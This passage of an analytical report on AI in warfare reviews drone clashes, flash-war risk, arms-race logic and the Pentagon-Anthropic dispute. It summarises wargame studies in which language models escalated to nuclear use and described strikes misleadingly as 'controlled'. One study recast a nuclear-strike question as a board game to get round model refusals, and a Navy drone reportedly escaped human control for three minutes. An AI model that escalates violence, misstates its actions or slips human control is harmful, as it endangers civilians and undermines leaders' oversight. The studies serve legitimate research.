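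Drone attacks followed, and India said Pakistan had sent 300 to 400 drones across the border in a single night. Pakistan said it had shot down dozens of Indian drones, including the Israeli-made Harop, which can circle over an area and dive at a radar when it detects the radar's signal. Each side had reasons to exaggerate what it shot down. On 10 May India struck several Pakistani air bases, including one near the headquarters that oversees Pakistan's nuclear weapons, and Pakistan attacked Indian bases in return. That afternoon, after American officials pressed both governments, senior officers from the two armies agreed by telephone to a ceasefire. Each side soon accused the other of violating it, but the ceasefire held.

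Heavy use of drones did not make the fighting uncontrollable. It lasted four days, and drones let both governments retaliate without risking a pilot. This is consistent with Lin-Greenberg's findings. But the drones did not satisfy either side, since within two days the fighting had moved from drones to attacks on air bases. Fear of nuclear war and American pressure could explain the ceasefire at least as well as the choice of weapons does.

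But it was a poor test of the flash-war mechanism. People chose the targets, and hours usually passed between rounds, so leaders had time to assess the damage and make phone calls. The United States could act as something like Scharre's missing referee only because it had days to do so. If the same number of exchanges had taken five minutes, the two armies' officers would hardly have had time to make a call.

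Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, still list India and Pakistan among the contemporary cases with a high risk of drawing in great powers. They attribute the Cold War's record of containing proxy wars partly to direct communication and to decisions that took hours, and worry that AI will shorten that time. The fighting in May 2025, though, grew out of a terrorist attack and a dispute older than either country's nuclear weapons. As in Talmadge's Cold War cases, technology was not the main cause. In a separate study, RAND supports Talmadge's view but considers the risk greatest when several technologies together worsen existing causes of conflict.

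### Why there has been no documented flash war

Nobody has publicly documented a flash war, and the nearest incidents show only part of how one would unfold. Scharre recounts that in Iraq in 2003, the day after a Patriot battery shot down a British jet, another battery's radar locked onto an American F-16, and the pilot destroyed the radar with a missile. A machine's action triggered an attack within moments, but a person fired the missile and the exchange went no further.

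The lack of any known flash war offers limited reassurance, because such a war requires both sides to have weapons that can attack the other's forces without human approval, and few such encounters have been possible. Most drones are still largely remote-controlled. Some drones on both sides in Ukraine can finish an attack on their own, but the front there is a poor test because the two sides were already at war and firing at each other all day. An automated exchange in cyberspace might have happened without becoming public.

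Governments may also keep such weapons out of the most dangerous situations. According to a Belfer Center assessment, the fully autonomous weapons envisioned for Taiwan's defence were at least five years from being ready, and the United States was unlikely to use them against a Chinese blockade because of the risk of escalation and because it is hard to see how advanced AI models reach their decisions.

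Armed forces have used automated air defences for decades without starting a flash war, largely because these systems do a narrow job. A ship's close-in gun protects only that ship and fires at objects that approach at a certain speed and on a certain path. The crew decides when to switch it on and can usually switch it off. The Pentagon's 2012 directive on autonomous weapons made it easier to approve supervised systems that defend a crewed ship or base against sudden attacks, provided they did not select people as targets.

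Such a gun also breaks the loop, because destroying an incoming missile does no damage to the ship that fired it, so the enemy's software has no new attack to respond to. The Sasakawa article describes the risk of escalation from such defences as relatively low when people can intervene, but warns that the defences may misidentify a civilian aircraft. Human operators can also cause failures. In 2003, a Patriot operator switched the battery from standby to "ready", apparently without realising that it was in auto-fire mode, and it shot down the American F/A-18.

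The margin of safety would shrink if armies connected these defences to weapons that shoot back. A radar that tracks an incoming shell can often calculate where it came from, and artillery crews already use such radars to aim their return fire. Automating the decision to fire would save perhaps a minute, which matters because enemy guns move soon after firing. If both armies automated it, each side's return fire would automatically trigger more fire from the other.

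## Language models as advisers in a crisis

A language model can influence a crisis without controlling any weapon. These programs learn from large amounts of text to write answers to requests, and military staffs have begun using them for some of the work that prepares a leader's decision. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) notes that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. That promise does not cover briefing papers, so a president may make the decision alone after reading a summary, a list of options and a forecast that a model helped to write.

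### Where a bias can enter

Suppose that during a naval standoff, a staff officer asks a model to condense 300 intelligence reports into one page. According to one report, the enemy's submarines have left port to avoid a typhoon. The summary mentions the departure but not the typhoon, so a leader who reads it thinks the enemy is preparing for war.

The staff then ask for courses of action. Small Wars Journal's *Accelerating Decision-Making* (2026) describes how the US Army's staff college used language models to analyse these, and recommends the approach to the rest of the army. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, imagine an officer who gives a model data on Russian troop movements and asks for ways to deter Moscow. If the model offers only a blockade, a cyberattack and a missile strike, a cautious leader can pick the mildest, but the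 list has no diplomatic option.

Finally, the staff may ask how the opponent will respond. *Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) evaluates an AI system that played the opponent in a wargame about a NATO crisis in the Arctic. If such a model wrongly predicts that the opponent will back down, making a threat will look safer than it is.

These errors can build on each other, because the summary often goes into the request for options, and the options go into the request for a forecast. In experiments at the US Army War College, reported by Military Strategy Magazine, models also lacked reliable calculation, real geographical reasoning and dependable long-term memory. A well-written plan may therefore depend on a ship that can't arrive in time.

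### The first wargames

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) tested five language models by having them run eight invented countries for 14 simulated days. The models were GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2.0, Llama 2 and GPT-4-Base. Each model played ten games starting from peace, ten from an invasion and ten from a cyberattack. Each day the models chose from 27 actions, which the team scored from −2 for steps such as opening peace talks to 60 for a nuclear attack.

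All five models escalated at first, and none showed statistically significant de-escalation over the 14 days in any scenario. In the peaceful scenario, GPT-3.5's escalation score rose the most, from an average of about 10 to 26. Nuclear attacks were rare, but escalation was often sudden, and the researchers could not predict its pattern.

GPT-4-Base escalated more than the other models. It had not gone through the usual training to produce the kinds of answers people rate highly, so a military staff would be unlikely to use it. A single model also ran all eight countries in each game. If that model tended to answer force with slightly more force, every country shared the tendency, as in the earlier example of two fleets whose responses kept growing.

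Rivera's team had no human players for comparison. Max Lamparth and colleagues (2024) had 214 national security experts play through a fictional crisis between the United States and China in teams, then had language models simulate the teams' responses. The models' responses broadly matched the experts', but the models could be more aggressive, and changes to the scenario strongly affected what they chose. The game had no nuclear options, so it can't show whether models are more likely than people to use nuclear weapons.

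### Which facts move a model's answer

*The Prompt War* (Chupilkin, 2025) examined which factors make a model favour war. The model, OpenAI's inexpensive GPT-4o-mini, played a national leader in five scenarios that resembled recent or feared wars. Chupilkin set each of seven factors, such as the chance of victory, to high or low, which gave 2⁷ = 128 versions of each scenario and 640 in all. He ran each version 100 times and asked the model for a score from 0 (definitely don't invade) to 100 (definitely invade).

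The average was 35. High domestic support added about 26 points and a high chance of victory about 23. Universal international condemnation subtracted 9 points, high military casualties 8, a severe economic shock 7 and high civilian casualties 6.

If an adviser responds this way, an error in the staff's estimates can have a large effect on its advice. Leaders often overrate their chance of a quick victory, and a model given the inflated figure may recommend war more strongly, which then looks like independent confirmation. High domestic support makes this worse. A better chance of victory added 31 points when support was high, compared with 15 when it was low.

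The ranking of the seven facts is less solid. "High" civilian casualties meant at least 10,000 deaths and "low" meant up to 5,000, while domestic support was either 25% or 65%. A wider gap in deaths might have produced a bigger effect. All the scenarios also ended with the same question, whether to invade Country B, even the one in which Country B was the ally asking for protection. That scenario received the highest average score. The model presumably took the question to be about going to war in general, but it is hard to be sure what its score measured.

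Chupilkin ran one scenario on four more models. The average score ranged from 2 for GPT-4o to 39 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and a higher chance of victory lowered Claude's score by about 8 points. Chupilkin calls the main drivers remarkably consistent, which seems too strong given these results.

### Turning the escalation down

Elbaum and Panter, both at the Council on Foreign Relations, asked whether an ordinary user could make a model less aggressive. They reran the peaceful version of Rivera's game with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training, ten times for each change they tried. One change lowered the "temperature", a setting that controls how often a model picks less likely words. The others added fewer than 50 words to an instruction of about 1,800 words.

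| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None (temperature 1.0) | 6.37 | |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Ask for a plan that balances goals and risks | 4.61 | 28% |
| Ask for ways to de-escalate | 2.76 | 57% |

A short summary of research on escalation reduced the score by only 8%. The request for ways to de-escalate reduced nuclear actions from an average of 0.08 per country per game to none, but the score on the last day was still 6.5, compared with 11.1 without the request.

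Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. Their results show that some of the aggression in the earlier study came from how its team set up the model. But they tested one small model, and they did not measure whether the countries achieved their aims, so a country that gave in to every demand would have scored very well. If 50 words of instructions can cut escalation by more than half, 50 other words could probably raise it. The person who writes the instructions may be a junior officer or a contractor whom the leader has never met.

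### Payne's simulated nuclear crises

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) used more capable models, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash, to play the leaders of two nuclear powers loosely based on the Cold War superpowers. Each model played six games against each rival and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games across seven scenarios.

Each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. They picked from 30 actions ranging from surrender to full nuclear war. When a model chose a nuclear-related action, the program had a 5–15% chance of replacing it with a more extreme one, to simulate an accident.

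The paper reports the highest level each model reached, as a share of its games:

| Level reached | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear signalling, such as announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| "Tactical use" or higher | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Threat to destroy cities, or higher | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| Full nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

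The paper reports that both sides signalled in 95% of games, and that at least one side reached the level labelled "tactical use" in 95%. The second figure may overstate actual use, because two of the actions above that level are only threats against cities. Payne states that players made such threats three times before anyone had used a nuclear weapon. If those were three separate games that never went further, nuclear weapons were used in 17 of the 21 games, or 81%, which is still very high.

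Full nuclear war happened in three games, and Gemini chose it in one of them. In the other two, GPT-5.2 chose a campaign of smaller nuclear strikes and a final warning, but the accident rule turned both choices into full nuclear war.

Deadlines seemed to change GPT-5.2's play. It reached tactical use in one of its six open-ended games and in all eight with a deadline. The scenarios also differed, though, so Payne can't fully separate their effect from that of the deadlines.

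Payne also measured how well the models predicted each other's moves, which matters if a staff wants to use them for forecasting. GPT-5.2 tended to underestimate its opponents' aggression, by at least 200 points on the 1,000-point scale in 11% of its predictions. In one game, Gemini wrote that GPT-5.2's repeated empty threats might conceal a real attack, but still predicted another threat. GPT-5.2 chose a final warning, which the accident rule turned into full nuclear war. Gemini had correctly predicted GPT-5.2's choice, but a leader who relied on that forecast would have been unprepared for the war.

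### What newer models do

Two studies from August 2026 used newer models, though neither repeated Payne's game. The larger is a benchmark by Jensen and colleagues at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) and the company Scale AI. Two specialists in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. The team then varied which country the model advised and how urgent the threat sounded. Eight American and Chinese models answered each of the 9,514 resulting prompts five times, giving about 380,000 answers.

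In the escalation scenarios, the share of answers in which a model chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of these were threats. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of its answers, but it was also the most likely to choose no escalation (58%).

Only 43% of the escalation prompts got the same answer in all five runs. A staff officer who asked twice might therefore receive two different recommendations, and one who wanted a particular answer could keep asking until it appeared. Running the question many times and showing the leader all the answers would be an easy precaution.

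The models' advice also varied with the country they were advising. Seven of the eight chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. CSIS's *Asking AI How to Respond to a Foreign Policy Decision*, an earlier benchmark without the nuclear focus, found that all eight models recommended more escalation to the United States, Britain and France than to China and Russia. If both sides in a crisis over Taiwan consulted the same model, Washington might get the more aggressive advice. Jensen and colleagues point out that giving different states different advice may be strategically sensible, and that they can't tell from their design whether it is.

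In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) tested nine models as advisers to a nuclear power whose opponent had no nuclear weapons and no way to retaliate. Each model made one final choice after nine fixed rounds of rising tension. Touchent instructed the models to win, in a prompt that didn't mention civilians or morality, and presented the task as a board game because several models refused when asked directly about a nuclear strike. For four of the models, the table gives the share of 30 runs that ended in a launch, with the prompt in English and then in Japanese.

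| Model | Losing | Level | Already winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100% / 100% | 100% / 93% | 100% / 97% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 53% / 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97% / 90% | 93% / 17% | 40% / 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90% / 43% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |

In a further test on the winning position, Touchent told Claude Sonnet which language to reason in. Given an English prompt, the model launched in 93% of runs when it reasoned in English and 37% when it reasoned in Japanese. Its Japanese reasoning often mentioned moral costs that were absent from the prompt. Touchent suggests that Japanese writing about nuclear weapons reflects more of the memory of their victims. This is plausible but untested, because outsiders can't inspect the training data.

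All three 2026 studies tested GPT-5.2, and their results differ so much that a single figure for its aggressiveness would mean very little without the test that produced it. The model launched in every English run of Touchent's game, even when it had almost won. It reached tactical nuclear use in one in six of Payne's open-ended games. In the benchmark, nuclear threats and nuclear use combined made up no more than 23% of its answers.

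### Whether the model or the game escalates

The rules of these games may explain much of the difference. In Payne's game, the side that chose the more extreme action gained territory, and a side with enough territory won. Threats against cities had little effect on territory until somebody used a nuclear weapon, which gave players a reason to use one. One scenario included the warning that "failure to act preemptively means certain destruction". Payne calls it somewhat alarming that no model ever chose any of the eight available concessions, but a model that kept conceding would have lost.

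League and Dawson, who work at a US nuclear weapons laboratory, got a different result when they let the models describe their own moves and set their own goals. The two nuclear powers in their game found a way out of a border crisis, and did so again after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. In a third version, the researchers told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, and the conflict turned nuclear. League and Dawson suspect that the objectives given to players, rather than the models themselves, cause the escalation. They ran each version only a few times and acknowledge that they can't yet tell whether this is so.

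If they are right, the finding is only partly reassuring. Military staffs plan towards objectives, often against a deadline. An officer who asks a model how to force an enemy off an island by Friday is giving it much the same instructions that led to nuclear attacks in the games.

League and Dawson propose a test that needs only a few hundred runs. It would keep the scenario and the model fixed, and vary only whether the game sets the goals and whether players choose from a menu. More runs without these variations wouldn't help. They compare this to weighing the same steak a hundred times with the butcher's thumb on the scale, which gives a precise but wrong answer.

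It is also unclear what the right answer would be, because no two nuclear powers have fought a nuclear war that could serve as a comparison. Models may simply repeat the history in their training data. In League and Dawson's Napoleonic games, France invaded Russia in 1812 regardless of earlier events in the game. Human players are an imperfect guide too, because they know that nobody will die and tend to act more boldly than real leaders would. The models also change quickly. Payne expected newer versions to replace the ones in the study soon, and by August other researchers were already testing the newer versions.

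### From the model's answer to the leader's decision

In most of these experiments the model's answer settles the matter. An adviser's answer has to persuade somebody. Suppose a leader would escalate in a share *h* of crises without advice, the model recommends escalation in a share *m*, and the leader adopts the model's recommendation in a share *w* of crises. The leader then escalates in:

(1 − *w*) × *h* + *w* × *m*

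Suppose a leader would escalate in 20% of crises without advice (*h*) and the model recommends escalation in 50% (*m*). If the leader adopts the advice one time in ten (*w*), they escalate in 23% of crises. If they adopt it half the time, they escalate in 35%. But if *h* were 60%, adopting the same model's advice half the time would lower the rate to 55%, so even a model that looks aggressive on its own can reduce escalation when the leader is more aggressive. Games between models measure only *m*. Lamparth's comparison with experts gives some idea of *h*, but neither kind of study measures *w*.

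A large experiment with serving personnel suggests that *w* may be low when the stakes are high. *Black Box Warfare*, whose abstract Schneier on Security reproduces in *AI for Military Support* (2026), tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel on a close copy of a real targeting system. They strongly distrusted the software's advice, especially when a strike would cause heavy collateral damage, although the more common fear about such systems is automation bias. The distrust weakened when the system explained its recommendations.

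This is encouraging, though it concerns strikes on targets, not whether to start or widen a war. A language model also gives an explanation with almost everything it writes, and that explanation may be unsound. In the game where GPT-5.2's smaller strikes became a full nuclear war, it had described them as "controlled" and "strictly limited", which might have persuaded a worried leader.

In a Taiwan crisis exercise, the Carnegie Endowment (2024) offered experts a hypothetical AI assistant that proposed military options. The experts immediately wanted to know how it worked and to compare its advice with that of the people around the table. Both checks are sensible, but they take time that a leader with a few minutes to judge a missile warning would not have.

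The advice may also be cautious. In the benchmark by Jensen and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended no escalation in more than half of its answers to the escalation scenarios. Distrust would then have a drawback, because a leader who ignores a model's advice also ignores its recommendations of restraint.

Researchers could measure *w* directly by giving officers the same crisis, randomly assigning them aggressive advice, cautious advice or none, and comparing their decisions. Giving half of each group an hour and the other half five minutes would show whether officers stop questioning the model when rushed.

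## Competition for speed and the rules on the use of force

Governments decide how long their officers may spend questioning a machine's advice. A government that would rather allow an hour may allow only five minutes because it expects its rival to do the same and fears losing the first battle. Fast, lightly tested systems could spread this way even among states that would all prefer to be careful.

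### Why rivals assume the worst

The security dilemma is harder to escape when one state's precautions consist of software. During the Cold War, each superpower could use satellites to count the other's missile silos, but satellites cannot show how much control a navy has automated. Two drone boats may look identical from above even if only one waits for a person's approval before it fires. The difference could be a single setting, which the navy could change an hour before a battle.

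A promise to keep people in charge is therefore hard to believe. Suppose an admiral has to decide whether to automate without knowing whether the rival navy has. Automating when the rival hasn't raises the fleet's risk of accidents. But if the admiral keeps slow human approval and the rival has automated, the rival might sink the fleet before anyone approves a shot. The second mistake looks worse, so the admiral automates. The rival's admiral faces the same uncertainty and makes the same choice.

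It is also difficult to tell who is ahead. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and that estimates of what it can do are often wrong. Two governments can therefore each conclude from the same evidence that they would probably win a war. A hidden cyberattack would make this worse, because a government might enter a confrontation without knowing that its enemy had already broken into its systems.

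### A race that neither side wants

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use a payoff table to set out the logic of the race to build AGI, and the table can be adapted to weapons. Suppose states A and B each choose between testing an automated weapon thoroughly and fielding it early. Higher numbers are better.

| | B tests first | B fields early |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests first** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
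| **A fields early** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

A does best if it has the faster force while B is still testing, and worst if B has the faster force while A is still testing. If both field their weapons early, neither gains an advantage and both have unreliable weapons.

By fielding early, A gets 4 instead of 3 if B tests, and 2 instead of 0 if B does not. The same is true for B, so both field early and get 2, although each would have got 3 if both had tested. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

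Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum present the table to argue against it. They think racing to AGI would endanger the winner as well as the loser, so the table makes racing look better than it is. They also object that the table treats the rival's choice as fixed. Racing makes a rival more likely to race, and offering to cooperate may make it less likely to do so.

### When it pays to wait

A state may lose battles if its weapons shoot at its own aircraft or if an enemy can fool them with cheap decoys. Suppose such failures reduce the payoff from fielding early by *f* points. Subtracting *f* requires treating the payoffs as real amounts, whereas Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use theirs only to rank the outcomes. Fielding early then yields 4 − *f* against a rival that tests and 2 − *f* against one that also fields early.

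If *f* is below 1, fielding early is still the better choice in every case. If it is above 2, testing is always better. Between those values, each state does best by copying the other. With *f* at 1.5, the table becomes:

| | B tests first | B fields early |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests first** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 2.5 |
| **A fields early** | A gets 2.5, B gets 0 | A gets 0.5, B gets 0.5 |

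If both are testing, neither now gains by stopping. But if A thinks there is a probability *q* that B has already fielded its weapon, A should keep testing only when:

3 × (1 − *q*) > 2.5 × (1 − *q*) + 0.5 × *q*, or *q* < 0.5

Because A cannot see B's software, it has to guess *q* from speeches, exercises and leaked documents. A boast by B's defence minister could push the guess above 0.5 while B's weapon is still in a laboratory. The example probably slightly overstates the danger of waiting, because an unreliable weapon also does less damage to the enemy.

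Commanders have reasons to care about reliability. *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It* (Hehir, 2026) describes a US Navy test in which a drone escaped human control for three minutes and capsized a tugboat, and the Coast Guard had to rescue the captain. An officer who saw this would probably want more tests. Kempkey and colleagues think the danger of hasty deployment depends on whether the gains in speed and capability outweigh militaries' preference for predictable systems.

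This preference gives less protection to everyone else. An army that keeps shooting down its own aircraft will fix the problem because it suffers the losses itself. If its software picks the wrong house, or turns a standoff at sea into a battle, other people suffer most of the initial harm. Competition may therefore produce weapons that serve their owners well but are dangerous to civilians or in a crisis. An army can also improve its weapons by testing them in someone else's war, and Kempkey and colleagues write that AI systems tested in recent wars are already spreading.

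### The Pentagon's case for haste

The Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the US defence department, published a strategy on 9 January that comes close to assuming the first payoff table. In it, Pete Hegseth orders the armed forces to become "AI-first". He describes military AI as a race in which "speed wins" and tells officials to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means how closely an AI system does what people intend.

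The strategy also contains practical orders. The armed forces should be able to deploy the latest commercial models within 30 days of their public release. Seven "Pace-Setting Projects" have six months to give a first demonstration. One of them, Agent Network, develops AI agents for tasks from planning and decision support to "kill chain execution". Another is supposed to turn intelligence into weapons "in hours not years". Project leaders report monthly, mainly on how quickly they deploy and how long each work cycle takes. Officials will review the funding of any military exercise that makes no meaningful use of AI.

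A "Barrier Removal Board" can waive requirements that Congress has not written into law. The strategy lists "test and evaluation", along with contracting and hiring, among the areas where officials must remove "blockers". It is unclear whether this means less testing or less paperwork around the same tests. In a speech reported by Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, Hegseth said the department now treats such barriers as "operational risks".

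If the software proves reliable, moving this fast may do little harm. But the strategy is public, and its order to put speed ahead of caution gives a Chinese planner who is trying to estimate *q* good reason to assume that American forces will automate early.

The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons still requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). A commander can meet that requirement by studying the situation and deciding to launch a weapon that then picks its own targets. Because the directive is the department's own policy, the secretary can change it without Congress's consent, but has to notify Congress within 30 days. As of April 2026, the Congressional Research Service knew of no public evidence that the Pentagon had put a frontier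 model (one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems) in an autonomous weapon.

### China's "intelligentised" warfare

Chinese military writers describe modern warfare as moving from an "informatised" stage, in which armies fight with networks and precision weapons, to an "intelligentised" stage, in which AI becomes central to planning and fighting. The Chinese government described intelligent warfare as "on the horizon" in its 2019 defence white paper, and in 2022 Xi Jinping told the Communist Party's congress that China would speed up the development of uncrewed, intelligent combat capabilities.

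Some of these writers expect people to lose control of the pace of war. Elsa Kania, then at the Center for a New American Security, wrote in 2017 that Chinese officers anticipated a battlefield "singularity", a point beyond which events would move too quickly for human minds and commanders would have to leave most decisions to machines. Western critics of a flash war worry about much the same future, but some of the officers saw it as something to prepare for.

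Chinese officials and experts have also expressed caution about military AI. In a 2021 position paper for the United Nations, the Chinese government warned that it could cause miscalculation and undermine strategic stability, and urged states not to use it to seek absolute military advantage. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister who now works on AI and security at Tsinghua University, and the retired American general John Allen have argued that their two countries should discuss restrictions on AI-enabled weapons, including which targets should be off limits. In 2024 Sam Bresnick of CSET reviewed dozens of Chinese journal articles on military AI and found doubts about whether China had good enough data and testing, and whether commanders could trust the resulting systems.

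The official statements are weak evidence of restraint, since a country behind in a technology has an interest in asking others to limit it. The technical doubts are more convincing, because Chinese experts were writing for each other about problems that could lead to defeat in a war. Rendall and colleagues think China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). But a government could stay out of that race and still automate its drones as fast as it can.

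An American official who reads only the Chinese doctrine will see a rival in a hurry, as will a Chinese official who reads only Hegseth's strategy. Both countries also have experts who want to wait, but neither can be sure how much influence the other's cautious experts have.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In 2026 a dispute over who decides when a system is reliable enough went to court. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the company gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans.

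In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive accepted that fully autonomous weapons might one day be critical to national defence. He argued that today's frontier models were "simply not reliable enough" to power such weapons, and that using them this way would put American troops and civilians at risk. He also wrote that the military, not private companies, makes military decisions, and that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. He said the company had offered to help make the systems more reliable, but the Pentagon had not accepted.

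The Pentagon objected mainly to a supplier setting limits at all. At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth called the company's concerns "understandable" but said other vendors had never raised them and would never hold "any veto power" over the department. The Pentagon has said it does not intend to use Claude for either disputed purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. Todd Blanche, a senior Justice Department official quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*, said operational control belongs to the president and the Pentagon, "not a tech company".

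Both positions have merit. An elected government is accountable for how its army fights, and a commander needs to know that a tool will keep working during a war. The company has studied how its models fail and may know better than its customer what the models can't do.

On 27 February, the day before the war with Iran began, Donald Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk, a label intended for suppliers that might sabotage or spy on the government, and told defence contractors to stop doing business with it.

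Two courts have since reached different results under different laws. In August the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it. The court found that the restrictions existed only in the contract. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not directly see how the military used the model.

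In September an appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the second designation by two votes to one. The majority held that the department had "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks the department considered necessary (ETV Bharat, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). The dissenting judge did not think the law covered "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case, and in November the government urged it to refuse (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026).

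The dispute shows how hard it is for one company to slow a military down, although neither case depended on whether a language model can safely choose targets. Amodei (2026) recalls in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that a deal between the Pentagon and OpenAI was announced on the same difficult day. AI companies face a payoff table of their own, in which the one that holds back may lose the work to a competitor and, in this case, much other business.

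War also weakened judicial oversight of the department. In April the appeals court had refused to suspend the designation while the case continued. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the judges as reluctant to manage how the department obtains AI "during an active military conflict".

### When fewer soldiers are at risk

Competition affects how states build weapons and can also affect how often they use them. Leaders who send soldiers into danger may have to explain any deaths to voters or other powerful people. If machines replace the soldiers, an operation that once seemed too risky may look worthwhile.

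Suppose a government values a raid at 10. It expects political damage of 8 from its own casualties and 5 from everything else, such as retaliation and angry allies. The total of 13 is more than the raid is worth. If drones reduce the damage from casualties to 1, the total falls to 6 and the government attacks.

Remotely piloted drones already keep pilots out of danger. Autonomy also lets one operator send out many drones, none of which needs a constant data link. A government could then attempt larger operations without risking more of its own people.

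The best evidence on whether unmanned weapons make it easier to use force comes from earlier drones. Between 2004 and 2018 the United States carried out roughly 400 drone strikes in Pakistan, where it was not prepared to fight a ground war. In 2011 the Obama administration argued that it could continue bombing Libya beyond the 60-day limit in the War Powers Resolution without approval from Congress. It reasoned partly that the operation did not amount to "hostilities" because there were no American ground troops and little risk of American casualties. On that reasoning, a legislature has less say over starting a war when its own country's soldiers face less risk. In survey experiments, the political scientists James Igoe Walsh and Marcus Schulzke found that Americans were more willing to support the use of force when it involved drones, although survey answers are limited evidence about actual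 decisions to go to war.

Much of this could have happened without drones. NATO bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days in 1999 with crewed aircraft and lost nobody in combat, and cruise missiles carry no crew. Some of the danger to the attacker's forces may also come later, because a strike that is safe for the people who launch it can provoke attacks on soldiers stationed elsewhere, as Iran's attacks on American forces have shown.

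Kempkey and colleagues cite a count of 61 active conflicts involving at least one state in 2024, the most since the data begin in 1946. It would be a mistake to blame AI for the overall number of wars, because most armies did not yet have much AI, and rivalry between great powers and the collapse of weak governments explain the number at least as well. There is fairly good evidence that lower risk to soldiers makes limited strikes easier to choose, but little evidence so far that autonomy has added to this effect.

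### Cheap weapons in more hands

A stealth bomber takes a rich country decades to develop, while a small drone needs a motor, a camera and a battery, which are all sold commercially. Autonomy would remove another obstacle by replacing the skilled pilot with software that is easy to copy. The Russian drone in Zaporizhzhia showed that such software can run on a cheap computer.

Smaller states have already gained from military drones. In 2020 Azerbaijan used Turkish and Israeli drones to destroy much of Armenia's armour and air defence in the war over Nagorno-Karabakh. People piloted most of these drones remotely. A year later, UN experts reported that forces allied with Libya's government had used a Turkish drone, the Kargu-2, that could attack without a data link to its operator. The experts did not establish that it had killed anyone while operating on its own.

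Armed groups are learning quickly too. Kempkey and colleagues cite figures for drone attacks by Mexican drug cartels:

| Period | Cartel drone attacks |
|---|---|
| 2020 | 5 |
| 2021 | 107 |
| 2022 | 233 |
| First half of 2023 | 260 |

At the 2023 rate, there would have been about 520 attacks in a full year, more than 100 times as many as in 2020. Men linked to the cartels later reportedly joined Ukraine's International Legion to learn how to fly combat drones. The attacks had multiplied before those reports, so the training cannot explain the increase.

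These figures show the spread of drones rather than of AI. Kempkey and colleagues say that what has moved from war zones so far is human skill, such as how to avoid jamming and fit drones into a group's existing tactics. Hehir fears that autonomous weapons could let terrorists and repressive governments carry out assassinations or even genocide. That fear is reasonable if the software becomes reliable and easy to obtain, but the cartels have made hundreds of attacks without such software.

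Powerful states also choose to arm smaller ones. Iran supplied drones and designs to the Houthis in Yemen for political reasons. Kempkey and colleagues describe a network through which China, Russia, Iran and North Korea already exchange military knowledge. If great powers refuse to enforce an arms embargo, it will fail whether or not the weapons contain AI.

The spread of drones made from parts that anyone can buy would matter for international order because it would make attackers harder to identify. If many states and groups can attack with these drones, a government may not know who attacked it, and may fail to respond or retaliate against the wrong state or group.

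### How practice wears down the rules

No world police force enforces the rules of war. States follow them partly because their leaders expect protests, sanctions or similar violations by other states if they don't. Customary international law develops from what states do and accept as lawful. When several states break a rule and suffer little for it, others may conclude that it no longer binds them.

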